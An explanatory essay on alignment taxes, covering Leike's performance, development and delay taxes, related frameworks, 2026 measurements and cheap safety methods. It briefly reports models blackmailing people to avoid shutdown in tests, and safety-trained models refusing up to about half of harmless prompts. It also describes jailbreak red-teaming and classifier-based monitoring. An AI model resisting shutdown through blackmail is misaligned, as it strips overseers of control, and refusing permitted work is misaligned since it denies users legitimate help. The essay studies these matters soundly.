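# Jan Leike's three alignment taxes and the case for cheap safety methods

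## What is an alignment tax?

An alignment tax is anything extra that a developer spends or gives up to align an AI system. Aligning a system means getting it to try to do what the people who build and use it want. This work takes researchers' time, computing and paid human labour. It can also delay a product and make the finished system worse at some tasks. People who work on AI safety care about the size of the tax because developers compete, and a company that can sell an unaligned system sooner or more cheaply has a reason to skip the work. Some writers call it a safety tax.

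The word "tax" is a metaphor here. In *Alignment Tax*, an entry in the wiki of the Alignment Forum (a site where alignment researchers discuss their work), the contributor markovial writes that the term covers developer time, extra computing and lost performance as well as money, and warns that the word can mislead readers into thinking only of money.

The same entry describes the two ends of the possible range. If the tax is zero, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one and requires no extra money, time or computing, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the other end, alignment would destroy all of the system's usefulness, take forever or need unlimited computing, which leaves a choice between unaligned AI and no AI. (This end is 100% if the tax is measured as lost performance, and infinity if it is measured as extra time or computing.) markovial expects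 the actual tax to fall somewhere between the two. A tax of exactly zero seems unlikely if alignment means that people check an AI's work, since people are slower and more expensive than an AI working alone. The tax can also be negative, because alignment work sometimes makes a model more useful to its customers.

### From pretrained model to assistant

Measuring an alignment tax requires a baseline. For the language models behind today's chatbots, the baseline is usually the pretrained model, a neural network trained only to predict text across an enormous collection of writing. The model learns facts, languages and programming from this training, but it responds to text by continuing the document. If a user types a question, the model may answer it, or it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

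Developers turn such a model into an assistant by further training. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which OpenAI used for the first ChatGPT. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Then people compare several of the model's own answers to one prompt and mark which they prefer. The developer uses these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. Training fits the scores so that the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Finally, the developer trains the assistant, over many rounds of trial and error, to give answers that the reward model scores highly. All of this takes time and money. The model can also get a little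 worse at, say, translation as it gets better at pleasing raters.

Answering questions with a trained model also takes computing, called inference-time compute to distinguish it from the computing used in training. A developer can often get better results from the same model by using more of it. The simplest way is best-of-n, which means generating n answers and keeping the best. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of problem right 30% of the time, and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of four attempts is right is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. The user benefits only if something, such as a reward model or a test that the answer has to pass, can pick out the right one, and the computing costs roughly four times as much. If an aligned model performs slightly worse, its developer can therefore often express the loss as the cost of the extra computing needed to make up for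 it.

### Paying the tax or reducing it

The earliest use of "alignment tax" that Wiktionary records is from a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had argued two years earlier that aligning an advanced AI adds a lot of development time.

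*Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020), the published version of the talk, distinguishes whether an AI is competent from whether it is trying to do what people want. Where these two properties conflict, the tax is the gap between them, or as Christiano put it, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". This is narrower than the definition at the head of this section. Christiano was talking about ability, while Yudkowsky had been worrying about time, and Wiktionary still defines the term only as a cost to an AI's capabilities. The rest of this discussion uses the broad sense, which also includes money and delay.

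Christiano also distinguished two ways to deal with the tax. One is to get developers to pay it, either by persuading a company or a government to bear the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned, or by helping rivals coordinate so that all of them pay. The other is to reduce the tax through technical research.

Researchers could reduce the tax by advancing the kinds of AI that are easy to align, in the hope that these overtake the others. MIRI's outlook was close to this. It held that some kinds of AI look very hard to align, so researchers should learn enough to build an easier kind. Researchers could also look for aligned versions of the algorithms that developers already use, each with a small alignment tax.

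According to markovial, an alignment tax is low enough if developers would accept what remains of it. A developer deploys the aligned system if the tax is smaller than the developer's safety budget, which is the amount of usefulness it is willing to give up for safety. Persuasion and regulation raise the budget, and research lowers the tax. Neither approach has to be sufficient alone, and developers who care only a little about safety could still adopt a method with a low enough tax.

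### Kokotajlo's three kinds of competitiveness

Which alignment taxes are worth reducing first depends on what the rivals are competing over. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo (2020) proposed three ways an AI system can be competitive. It is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build or operate, and date-competitive if its makers can have it ready as soon as the others, or not much later.

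The case for treating date separately rests on an example. Suppose that at some level of ability an AI project takes off, with performance rising sharply and costs collapsing inside a single laboratory, until the system's owner has a decisive advantage over everyone else. A second project is working on a system with double the capability at half the cost, but will finish it 100 days after the first. The second project loses because the contest is over before it can use its advantages in quality and price.

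Kokotajlo set two other futures beside this one. In a slow economic takeover, billions of AI agents come to dominate the world economy over several decades. Performance and cost then decide which designs spread, and a delay of 100 days hardly matters. In a drawn-out struggle between powerful factions, fought with propaganda and coalition-building, each side wants the cleverest AI advisers it can get and does not much mind what they cost. An alignment method can therefore be affordable in one future and hopeless in another. Training state-of-the-art systems to hold human values, for instance, struck Kokotajlo as cheap and good for performance but slow to get right, which suits the slow takeover and is fatal in the sudden one. (Kokotajlo called these judgements "hot takes", and the three futures were illustrations, not forecasts.)

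The scheme was motivated by a worry about any plan in which aligned AI has to compete with unaligned AI. The worry was that at least one unaligned system would gain an advantage by cutting ethical corners that the aligned ones wouldn't. Kokotajlo thought this advantage might be small, in which case only extremely intense competition on cost and performance would be dangerous. The length of the competition also matters, because a long one gives ruthless designs time to win out and a very short one leaves no time to align anything. Kokotajlo tentatively hoped for something in between.

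Readers on the forum LessWrong liked the distinctions but immediately suggested dropping one. Christiano would merge performance and cost, because spending more can usually improve performance. He therefore thinks of a system as "competitive with X% overhead". He applied this even to nuclear weapons, which can be compared with conventional explosives by how much more an equally destructive bombing campaign would cost. He thought the conversion works for differences of 10% or so but poorly for enormous ones, because nobody has a clear picture of what spending a thousand times more on an older technology would look like. In his own alignment scheme, iterated distillation and amplification, a person answers questions with a model's help, the model learns to imitate the two of them together, and the cycle repeats. Christiano wanted the scheme to match unaligned systems with an overhead of at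 most about 10%, but admitted that existing versions were nowhere near that target.

Kokotajlo replied that the exchange rate between performance and price varies too much to be expressed as one number. Doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter in the slow takeover, but to a hundredth in the struggle between factions. This seems right, so a percentage overhead is informative only to someone who also knows the market or conflict the system is entering.

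Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, wanted to merge cost and date instead. He had been sorting alignment proposals by how hard the system is to train and how useful it is once trained, a distinction he published two months later in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020). He calls a proposal training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could carry it out without losing that lead, and performance-competitive if the finished system would do what people want advanced AI to do. In one of the eleven proposals, the safety work itself could use up the lead. An overseer inspects the model for deception at intervals during training, and if the training tends to produce models too opaque to pass, the team may be stuck at the inspection for a long time while others go ahead. Because doing nothing is perfectly safe but helps nobody, Hubinger thinks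 a proposal has to be both aligned and competitive.

Kokotajlo had two doubts about this merger. First, cost and date may trade off against each other, because some alignment schemes are well worked out but need huge amounts of computing, while others need little computing but a lot of slow, careful tinkering. Second, the cost of operating a system does not belong under training, though Kokotajlo expected this to matter much less than the cost of creating the system. A third commenter leaned towards grouping performance with date, and Hubinger remarked that they had then covered every combination.

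### Leike's version

Jan Leike came to the subject through practical work. After a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory at the Australian National University, he worked on early versions of RLHF at DeepMind. At OpenAI he was one of two leads of the team that made InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained with RLHF to follow instructions, and the forerunner of ChatGPT. By 2023 he was co-leading OpenAI's project on aligning systems much smarter than people. In the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he said he expected machine learning in general to become good at designing and running experiments automatically. He thought alignment researchers should work on automating the harder part, deciding what to investigate next. He moved to Anthropic in 2024, where his team studies how to align an AI that does alignment research.

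Leike wanted alignment to be inexpensive before the word "tax" was in use. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 paper he wrote with David Krueger, Tom Everitt and other colleagues, lists "economical" among the properties a solution should have. Taken literally, this requires a tax of zero, because training an aligned agent should bring no disadvantage in cost or performance over other ways of training one. The aim is that nobody is tempted to build an unaligned agent.

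Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) sets a less strict goal, a tax "as low as possible". Leike published it that December on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He was then leading the safety team at OpenAI, according to *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, a reader's summary on LessWrong. Leike divides the tax into lost performance, development cost and delay before deployment, and credits the researcher Richard Ngo with the framing of the last.

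In Christiano's terms, the post is mostly about reducing the tax. Leike takes developers' incentives as given and asks how low the tax must be for companies to adopt alignment methods. He discusses the other response only briefly. He says that companies in a fiercely competitive market cannot bear high taxes unless someone enforces alignment standards on all of them, and he calls slowing or pausing AI progress a very difficult coordination problem. He makes one major exception for AI systems that do alignment research, where he is willing to accept a large performance tax.

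Leike's three taxes look like Kokotajlo's three kinds of competitiveness under other names, though the match is not exact. A reader's comment pointed him to both Kokotajlo's essay and Hubinger's. Kokotajlo counted the expense of operating a system as part of its cost. Leike prefers to measure lost performance by the extra inference-time compute needed to restore it. This measure in effect combines performance and cost as Christiano does, but only for a model in use, and it gives weight to the operating costs that Kokotajlo had expected to matter little. Kokotajlo also compares any two rival systems, while Leike compares a model with what it would have been without the alignment work.

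Kokotajlo, whom Leike thanks for feedback on the post, later added a note to the LessWrong copy of his own essay. He wrote that Leike had independently thought of a very similar scheme, and that he liked Leike's somewhat more. Leike's version has an advantage for predicting whether a company will adopt a particular safety method. A model can fall behind its rivals for many reasons unrelated to safety, and Leike's baseline excludes them.

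## What are Leike's three taxes and how large are they?

Leike measures all three taxes relative to a pretrained model. The performance tax is how much worse the model becomes at some capability because of alignment. The development tax is the effort and money spent aligning it. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn the pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one. Researchers have measured the performance tax many times, but figures for the other two are rare, and the most useful ones are still Leike's estimates from 2022.

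### Lost performance

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike defines the performance tax separately for each capability. There is a tax on a capability if the aligned model scores lower on it than the pretrained model. The same model can therefore have a tax on translation and a negative tax on answering questions.

Leike prefers to count the extra inference-time compute needed to make up for a drop in a test score, because the drop itself has no obvious monetary value. If alignment lowers a model's score from Z to Z′, and the model needs T% more compute to get back to Z, the tax is T%.

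If a model uses best-of-n to generate k answers for a share p of tasks and generates one answer for each of the rest, it generates pk + (1 − p) answers per task on average instead of one, so the overhead is p(k − 1). Best-of-2 on every task adds 1 × (2 − 1), or 100%. Best-of-4 on a tenth of tasks adds 0.1 × (4 − 1), or 30%. Leike's post gives 40% for the second example because he multiplied 4 by 10% without subtracting the one answer each of those tasks would have needed anyway. A commenter on *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* pointed out the mistake.

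Equal drops in score can take different numbers of extra attempts to make up. Suppose alignment lowers a model's success rate from 50% to 40%, its attempts are independent, and a reliable test picks out any right answer. A second attempt raises the chance of success from 40% to 64%, so making two attempts on about 42% of tasks brings the average back to 50%, which is a 42% tax. If the success rate falls from 20% to 10% instead, two attempts at every task reach only 19%, so the tax is more than 100%. If the aligned model always refuses a certain kind of question, more attempts won't help with those questions.

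### Concentrating the cost on risky actions

By the same formula, a developer could afford a very large tax on a few tasks. In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Gooen (2026) proposes reserving expensive safety measures for the small share of an AI system's actions that could lead to catastrophe. Spending 100 times as much on 0.1% of actions adds 0.001 × 99, or about 10%, to the total cost. The money could pay for extra checks while the system is running, or for a separate model that is more transparent or more heavily vetted.

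All of this depends on recognising the risky actions beforehand. Gooen thinks some are fairly obvious, such as work on developing and deploying the most advanced models. Developers could also arrange the work so that only a very small share of the system's activity is critical. Companies already do something like this when they give a few trusted employees access to the bank account and make everyone else file a request.

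A commenter on *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* asked what the "top n% of tasks" was a percentage of, since developers already run classifiers on every prompt to detect dangerous use. The reply was that those classifiers mainly block hazardous questions, whereas the proposal concerns legitimate work where mistakes would be very damaging, such as changes to a production database.

The 10% figure is quite sensitive to errors in the sorting. If the developer can't tell the risky 0.1% from similar-looking actions and has to treat 1% of them as risky, the overhead rises from 10% to 99%. If the sorting misses a risky action, that action gets no extra protection. Gooen accepts that risk might be spread across too many tasks for the developer to concentrate the spending, but doesn't expect this.

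### InstructGPT

The standard example of a performance tax comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which reported that RLHF made GPT-3 worse at several public tests. These included answering questions about a passage of text (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most sensible continuation of a description (HellaSwag), and translating French to English. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original pretraining text into the RLHF stage, and raters liked the resulting model as much as the one trained without it.

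On the kinds of prompts that OpenAI's customers were sending, alignment had the opposite effect. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the same-sized GPT-3 model 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples to steer it. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a neural network.) They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. The computing needed to run a model grows roughly in proportion to its parameters, so the small model produced answers that raters liked better while using about 1% of the computing. By Leike's measure, this is a huge negative tax on following instructions.

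Leike cautions that these comparisons leave out content restrictions and other safety measures. A model that refuses legitimate requests may have a further performance tax. Most of the recent measurements concern training models not to help with harmful requests, which is the part of alignment these comparisons omit.

### Measurements from 2026

Safety training can damage other abilities if both depend on the same features inside the network. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, describes this geometrically. A model represents text internally as a long list of numbers, which is a point in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each capability to another. The safety direction has length 1, and the tax rate τ is the squared length of the part of it that lies within the space spanned by the capability directions. With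 a single capability at an angle α to safety, τ is cos²α. If the angle is a right angle, τ is zero and the developer can improve safety without affecting the capability.

If the developer can change the model only by a fixed amount and must leave every capability unchanged, the largest possible safety gain is √(1 − τ) times what it would be if capabilities could change. At a tax rate of 0.2, that is 89% of the gain. Young also predicts that some of the overlap between safety and the capability will shrink in larger models, because it comes from packing too many features into too few dimensions. The rest is a real overlap that making the model larger won't remove.

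Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, tested a training method built on a similar idea, called gradient projection. Each step of safety training normally changes the network's parameters in the direction that improves safety fastest, given by a vector called the gradient. The researchers used a few hundred ordinary examples to estimate which directions matter for helpfulness and truthfulness, then removed the part of each safety step that lay along those directions. If g is the safety gradient and the columns of U are the protected directions (perpendicular to each other and of length 1), training follows g − U(Uᵀg) instead of g. The method re-estimates the protected directions every few steps because they shift as the model changes.

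The experiments used 10,000 safety examples and two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. In the longest version of the training, the model first learned to imitate good answers, then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The scores below are percentages, and higher is better.

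| Test | Llama before | Llama after safety training | Llama with projection | Qwen before | Qwen after safety training | Qwen with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests (StrongReject) | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Coping with adversarially altered text (AdvGLUE) | 46.3 | 34.5 | 43.7 | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 |
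| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |

The tax from ordinary safety training was very uneven on Llama, which lost 24 points on following instructions but only 2 on general knowledge. Projection recovered 14 of the 24 points but left the model slightly less safe. On Qwen, projection restored nearly all of the lost instruction-following, although general knowledge ended up lower than with ordinary safety training.

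On Llama, projection raised the paper's headline figure, an "average gain", from 19.7% to 33.0%. This figure works out as the mean percentage change over ten tests, four of which are safety tests, so it does not measure the tax. A single safety test, on which Llama's score rose from 15.8 to 45.8, accounts for 19 of the 33 points.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. One of them, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 65.5 on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge before safety training. Five other safety methods lowered the average to between 60.0 and 63.5. The group's own method, which uses projection whenever the safety gradient conflicts with the reasoning gradient, lowered it to 64.8.

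Sun, Liu and colleagues overstate their result when they describe the tax as effectively eliminated. The score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7, but small gains on other tests partly offset this drop in the average. The differences between methods are also fragile, because one of the five tests is a 2024 mathematics competition with just 30 problems, and getting one more problem right raises the overall average by 0.7 points.

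Safety training also made the model refuse far more harmless prompts, which the five tests did not measure. The refusal rate on harmless prompts that only look dangerous rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced it to 22.3%. The safety scores show that the model with the 64.8 average was trained without those examples, so the model that kept most of its reasoning ability also refused almost half of the harmless prompts.

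In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) asked whether safety reduces helpfulness more in some languages than in others. They took four released models and made a second version of each by removing the internal direction that produces refusals. Both versions answered harmless prompts that look dangerous in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful. They measured the reduction by the win rate of the version without refusals, so 50% means that the two versions are equally helpful.

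On average, the tax in the five other languages was 19.3 points higher than in English for Gemma 3 27B and 10.9 points higher for Qwen2.5 72B. It was only 0.6 points higher for Llama 3.3 70B, and 10.3 points lower for Qwen3 32B. On ordinary prompts, which don't look dangerous, Gemma's gap fell to 6.2 points and Qwen2.5's disappeared. Whether the tax is higher in other languages therefore depends on the model and the prompt.

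The word "cost" is misleading for some of these models. Gemma's "cost" was about 17% in English and 37% in other languages, both well below 50%. The judge usually preferred the aligned version in every language, so speakers of other languages still benefited, though less than English speakers. Removing the refusals may also have damaged the baseline, since Gemma's average on general multilingual tests fell from 66.0 to 62.2.

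In a cleaner experiment, Yoon and colleagues also trained two versions of Qwen3 8B from the pretrained model on data that differed in only 20,000 examples. These were English safety examples for one version and ordinary instructions in several languages for the other. The version without safety data won 57.9% of the comparisons in English but only 41.6% on average in four other languages. The tax was therefore larger for English speakers. This baseline is unaligned as far as safety goes, but both versions had learned to follow instructions, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of that training.

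These numbers don't show which tax is largest, because the studies started from different kinds of models and didn't all use the same measure. Sun, Zhang and colleagues started from released assistants that had already been through alignment training, so their figures leave out any loss from that training. Sun, Liu and colleagues started from a reasoning model, and Yoon and colleagues mostly from models with their refusals removed. The first two groups report test scores, and the third reports win rates. None of them reports how much extra inference-time compute would make up for the loss, which is the figure Leike wanted.

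*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, avoids comparing numbers across papers when differences in method change what the numbers measure. It also describes an experiment in which changing only the prompt's formatting changed GPT-3.5's accuracy, with a median spread of 6.4 points across tasks. That spread is larger than any of the average reasoning losses above, so a tax of one or two points on a single test is weak evidence of a real loss.

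### Development cost

All of these figures measure lost performance. The best-known figure for the development tax is Leike's "pretty rough" guess that InstructGPT cost about 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. This includes the cost of compute, the researchers' work, writing the RLHF software, and hiring and managing the raters.

Computing was probably a small part of the cost. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, repeats the figures that the InstructGPT team published for its largest models. The imitation stage took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning stage took 60, while pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640. (A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine doing a million billion operations a second for a day.) Together the two stages used 1.8% as much computing as pretraining. These figures leave out the human labelling. If Leike's guess is about right, most of the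 money was spent on people and experiments, not on the final training runs.

The development tax depends little on the size of the model, partly because paying a person to compare two answers costs the same whether a large or a small model wrote them. Leike thought aligning a language model ten times larger or smaller would have taken a similar amount of effort. Work that cost 10% of GPT-3's budget would then be 1% of the budget for a model ten times as expensive. But he expected companies to spend more on aligning their larger models, because a bigger investment justifies a bigger team, so the percentage may not fall that far.

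Leike also considers counting the whole alignment research community's work as part of the development tax on artificial general intelligence. If there is a solution that keeps working however capable models become, this work would only have to be done once. He doesn't count it toward the tax on current models, since they can be made more aligned without it.

The 2026 papers contain a few small figures on development. Sun, Zhang and colleagues report that safety fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes on its own and 2 hours 56 minutes with projection. Mixing in general training data, an older way to protect a model's abilities, took 4 hours 5 minutes. Projection reduced the performance tax but added about 60% to the training time, which hardly matters for a run this short. Sun, Liu and colleagues needed 1,024 processors to apply their method to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Neither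 paper estimates the cost of the researchers' time, and there seems to be no recent public estimate like Leike's for a leading commercial model.

### Delay before deployment

The time-to-deployment tax is large because the work happens in sequence. Leike lists seven steps for models like InstructGPT and ChatGPT. They start with collecting prompts, continue through the stages of RLHF, from gathering example answers to reinforcement learning, and end with a human evaluation of the result. Each step usually needs some debugging and repetition, and a delay in one holds up the next.

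Aligning GPT-3 this way took OpenAI about nine months. Leike wrote that by the end of 2022 the team could produce "a pretty good model" within three months, because it could reuse much of the data and code. Later methods can also remove steps. DPO, for example, needs neither a reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop, though people or another model still have to supply a preferred and a rejected answer for every training prompt.

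Leike himself calls this calculation flawed, because at some point the same techniques will stop working on more capable models. RLHF relies on people being able to tell which of two answers is better. Once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, Leike wants other AI systems to help with the judging, but the tools for doing this well were still under development when he wrote. The fall from nine months to three is therefore a poor guide to future delays, because it came from repeating a process the team already knew. Once that process stops working, aligning a new model will have to wait until researchers find another.

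## Why does Leike want safety methods to be cheap, and when may they be expensive?

Leike wants all three taxes to be low so that companies will adopt alignment methods. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he argues this both for companies with competitors and for a company without any.

### The market argument

Several companies sell access to large language models, and Leike assumes that their pretrained models are about equally capable. Suppose one company aligns its model more thoroughly than the others do, and this makes the model worse at writing code. Customers who care about code can then move to a rival whose model is less aligned but codes better. The more aligned model loses market share, which discourages companies from using the method that made it worse.

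Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in such a market. By his measure, a 10% tax means 10% more computing for the same results, so the company has to charge about 10% more or accept a smaller profit. He expects this could lose the company a lot of customers in the long run, especially those whose software sends requests to the model through an API, because they can switch to another company's model very easily.

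The argument holds only if rivals' models are about equally good before alignment, customers notice the loss and can leave, and nobody enforces the same safety standards on every company. A company that is far ahead could accept a considerable alignment tax and still sell the best model. The 10% figure is a guess, since Leike gives no data on how many customers leave over a difference of that size.

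Leike's second argument would apply even to a monopolist, which would earn less from a weaker model and have less reason to invest in expensive alignment work. It would also lose revenue each day it held back a model that customers would have paid to use unaligned. But a monopolist that pays the tax only makes less money, while a company with rivals might lose its business. Neither argument applies to alignment work that customers like, such as the training that made InstructGPT follow instructions.

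Leike gives DALL·E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, as an example of a product that may have lost users because of an alignment tax. OpenAI launched it with cautious safety restrictions that also hindered some legitimate uses. Its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. Leike calls this only a correlation, because the products differed in several other ways. For example, anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it for free, while DALL·E 2 still had a waiting list when Stable Diffusion came out. The example fits his argument, but we can't tell from it how many users the restrictions drove away.

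### The exception for alignment research

Leike accepts much higher performance taxes for automated alignment research, the use of AI systems to work out how to align AI systems. Everyone benefits from progress on alignment, so he thinks researchers should share it freely, and an AI that produces it doesn't have to win customers. In the AXRP interview he said such a system "just has to be useful to us". The alternative is to hire more human researchers, which is hard to do on a large scale.

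Part of the tax he had in mind comes from training the system in a safer but less effective way. A developer could train it on the results of entire research projects, which might make it more capable. Leike would rather give it small, self-contained tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper, and have people judge each answer without waiting to see how the project turns out. The system then doesn't need to pursue long-term goals. He admits this could hold back its abilities "a whole bunch", but cares more about being able to trust it with the work.

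How much tax is affordable depends on how much research there is to do. In one of Leike's two scenarios, each new generation of AI needs a fixed amount of alignment work. In his example, this work would cost 1% of the new model's development cost without a tax. A 1,000% tax makes the work cost 11 times as much, or 11% of the development cost. A tax this high would ruin a commercial product, but here the increase is only 10% of the development cost.

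Leike warns that this works only if the tax doesn't rise much from one generation to the next. Each generation's aligned models do the research for the following one, so a higher tax on those models makes the next round of research more expensive. If the tax rose tenfold, to 10,000%, the same work would cost 101% of what it costs to develop the new model. After another tenfold rise, it would cost about ten times as much as the model.

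In the other scenario, researchers search once for a solution that keeps working however capable AI becomes. Leike uses X for the total cost of this search, including the tax, and Y for the amount humanity could raise for it before it is too late. Humanity can afford the search if Y is greater than X. For example, if humanity could raise $500 billion and the search would cost $2 billion without a tax, a 10,000% tax would bring the cost to $202 billion. Removing the tax would save $200 billion, but humanity could afford the search either way.

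Leike concludes that the tax makes little difference to the outcome unless the untaxed cost is very close to Y. This is right for small taxes but too strong for the large ones he is willing to accept. With a 10,000% tax, the search becomes unaffordable once its untaxed cost passes Y/101, which is about 1% of what humanity could raise, or about $5 billion in the example.

He ends by saying that a 10-fold or even 100-fold performance tax could be acceptable, depending on the numbers. A 100-fold tax is easier to accept for the single search than for the repeated work. If the repeated work starts at 1% of the development cost, a 100-fold tax raises it to 100%, which roughly doubles the cost of every new model.

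Delay still matters in both scenarios. If alignment research can't keep up with AI capabilities, the only option left is a slowdown or pause, which Leike considers very hard to coordinate. The development tax matters too, because people have to build and align the automated researcher before it can do alignment research. Leike therefore wants to minimise both the delay and the development tax, and concludes that the work has to start as early as possible.

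A performance tax can also delay research if the researchers can't get more computing. In 2023, OpenAI planned to give Leike's team four years and 20% of the computing the company had secured by then. If computing is the only limit, a 1,000% tax makes the research take 11 times as long, so the team would meet a four-year deadline only if the work would take less than about 4.4 months without the tax. A large performance tax is therefore much easier to accept for a lab that can buy more computing than for one with a fixed allocation.

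Leike's January 2026 post, *Alignment is not solved*, doesn't discuss alignment taxes, but nothing in it contradicts his earlier view of them. He writes that a human-level automated alignment researcher is now in sight. If it has poor judgement about which experiments are worth running, he suggests, among other things, letting it try many of them, filtering the results and repeating the most interesting experiments several times. This would use far more computing than a researcher with better judgement, so in effect he still accepts a large performance tax for research. He worries more about time, because AI is starting to automate AI research and capabilities may soon improve much faster.

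The post also suggests that some alignment work on current models is inexpensive. Anthropic's models had taken harmful actions in tests, such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. According to Leike, a modest set of new training data and prompts reduced this to essentially zero, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5. He repeats his earlier warning that many current methods won't work the same way once people can't understand what the models do.

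### Two inexpensive methods

For products, Leike's argument favours methods that developers can easily add to what they already do. Tice, Radmard and colleagues make the same case in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), where they expect developers to adopt a safety technique more readily if it is simple to implement and does little damage to the model's abilities. Their own technique only adds documents to the pretraining data. Other language models wrote these documents, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well.

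The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with the added documents making up about 1% of the training data. They tested the models on scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. The share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% on scenarios like those in the documents, and from 40% to 6% on a separate set that the documents were not written to match. The benefit lasted through later training as an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them.

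The average score on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45%, but scores on an easy science test and a test of physical common sense each fell by 11 percentage points. A version that needs less compute adds the documents only at the end, in an extra billion tokens (words or pieces of words) after the first 550 billion. It worked nearly as well. After assistant training, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the full version, and its average capability score was 47%. A developer could therefore apply this version to an existing model with about 0.2% more training data.

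Tice and colleagues call the tax minimal, which is a little generous. They describe scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU as largely unchanged, but in the cheaper version the score fell from 53% to 47%. Some of the drop may be chance, since the team could afford to train each version only once. The models are also far smaller than commercial ones, so both the benefit and the tax could differ at commercial scale.

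Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, have become much cheaper. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give harmful answers despite its safety training. The classifiers are separate models that check prompts and answers and block dangerous ones, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that Claude generates from a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

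Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing to be practical. An improved version reduced the success rate of a set of test jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate for harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. This version also needed 23.7% more computing than the model alone, more than twice the tax that Leike thought might be prohibitive.

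The 2026 version needs about 1% more compute, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Most of the saving comes from a probe, a very simple classifier that reads numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer. The probe checks every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. This resembles Gooen's idea of concentrating expensive safety measures on the riskiest actions.

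Anthropic reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which Leike co-authored, reports a smaller improvement in a direct comparison.

| System | Computing, compared with the previous generation | Serious jailbreaks found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
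| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

On these figures, refusals fell by about a third between the previous generation and the final system, while the computing needed fell by more than 96%. The final system refuses slightly more than the one immediately before it but uses an eighth of the computing. Its jailbreak rate is uncertain because it is based on a single serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. Still, the final system was apparently harder to break than the previous generation, so the lower tax did not come from weaker protection.

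### What Anthropic paid for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's releases in 2026 are a test of whether a company will accept a high alignment tax. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of organisations that defend or maintain important software, because the model was so good at hacking. General users had to wait until June for a model of that class, Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable's classifiers pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would block some harmless requests.

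Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the month before the launch, the company also moved people from other teams to work on the safeguards and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them.

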